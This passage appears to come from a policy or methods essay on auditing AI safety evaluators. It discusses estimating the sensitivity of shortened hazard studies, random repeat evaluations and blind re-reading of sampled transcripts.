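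Sensitivity is the hardest item on the list to supply. Frakes and Wasserman urged the patent office to run controlled experiments with examination time, and AI evaluators could do this with little extra work. Staff on a 15-week study would record their verdict after five weeks and then continue. If ten such studies found a hazard by the end, but only five of the early verdicts had reported it, a five-week study would have about half the sensitivity of a full one. Ten cases would give only a rough estimate, and it would leave out hazards that even the full studies missed.

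### Second checks

Another remedy is to have a second team repeat some finished evaluations, chosen at random. Suppose the invented evaluator reserves 15 of its 60 weeks for a full study of one model that has passed its first check. Each of the 12 first checks then shrinks from five weeks to 3.75. If each lost week again lowers sensitivity by four percentage points, the first checks have a sensitivity of 45% and find 1.35 hazards on average. The model chosen for the second study has about a 15% chance of being hazardous, so that study adds about 0.14 to that average. The total is nearly the same as the 1.5 hazards the evaluator would find with no second check.

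The second study also provides evidence about how good the first checks are, and it barely reduces the number of hazards found. This small reduction depends on the four-point assumption. If staff need the first two weeks to connect their tools, they lose 1.25 of only three useful weeks, which weakens the first checks much more.

Checking part of an evaluation is cheaper and faster than repeating all of it. If the 12 studies produce 6,000 transcripts, a second reader can go through a random 300 in about 50 hours. If the reader disagrees with 12 of the original verdicts and turns out to be right each time, the error rate in the sample is 4%, and the rate across all 6,000 is probably between 2% and 7%. A sudden rise from one quarter to the next would be a sign that the evaluator's staff were working too fast. Rereading transcripts can't reveal a hazard that the original tests never brought out,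 so the evaluator still needs to do an occasional full repeat.

The second reader should not see the first verdict and should read the transcripts in random order. Ibanez and Toffel found that each extra violation at one establishment raised an inspector's citations at the next by 1.51%. If the second reader started with all the transcripts from a badly behaved model, the next model might look worse than it was.
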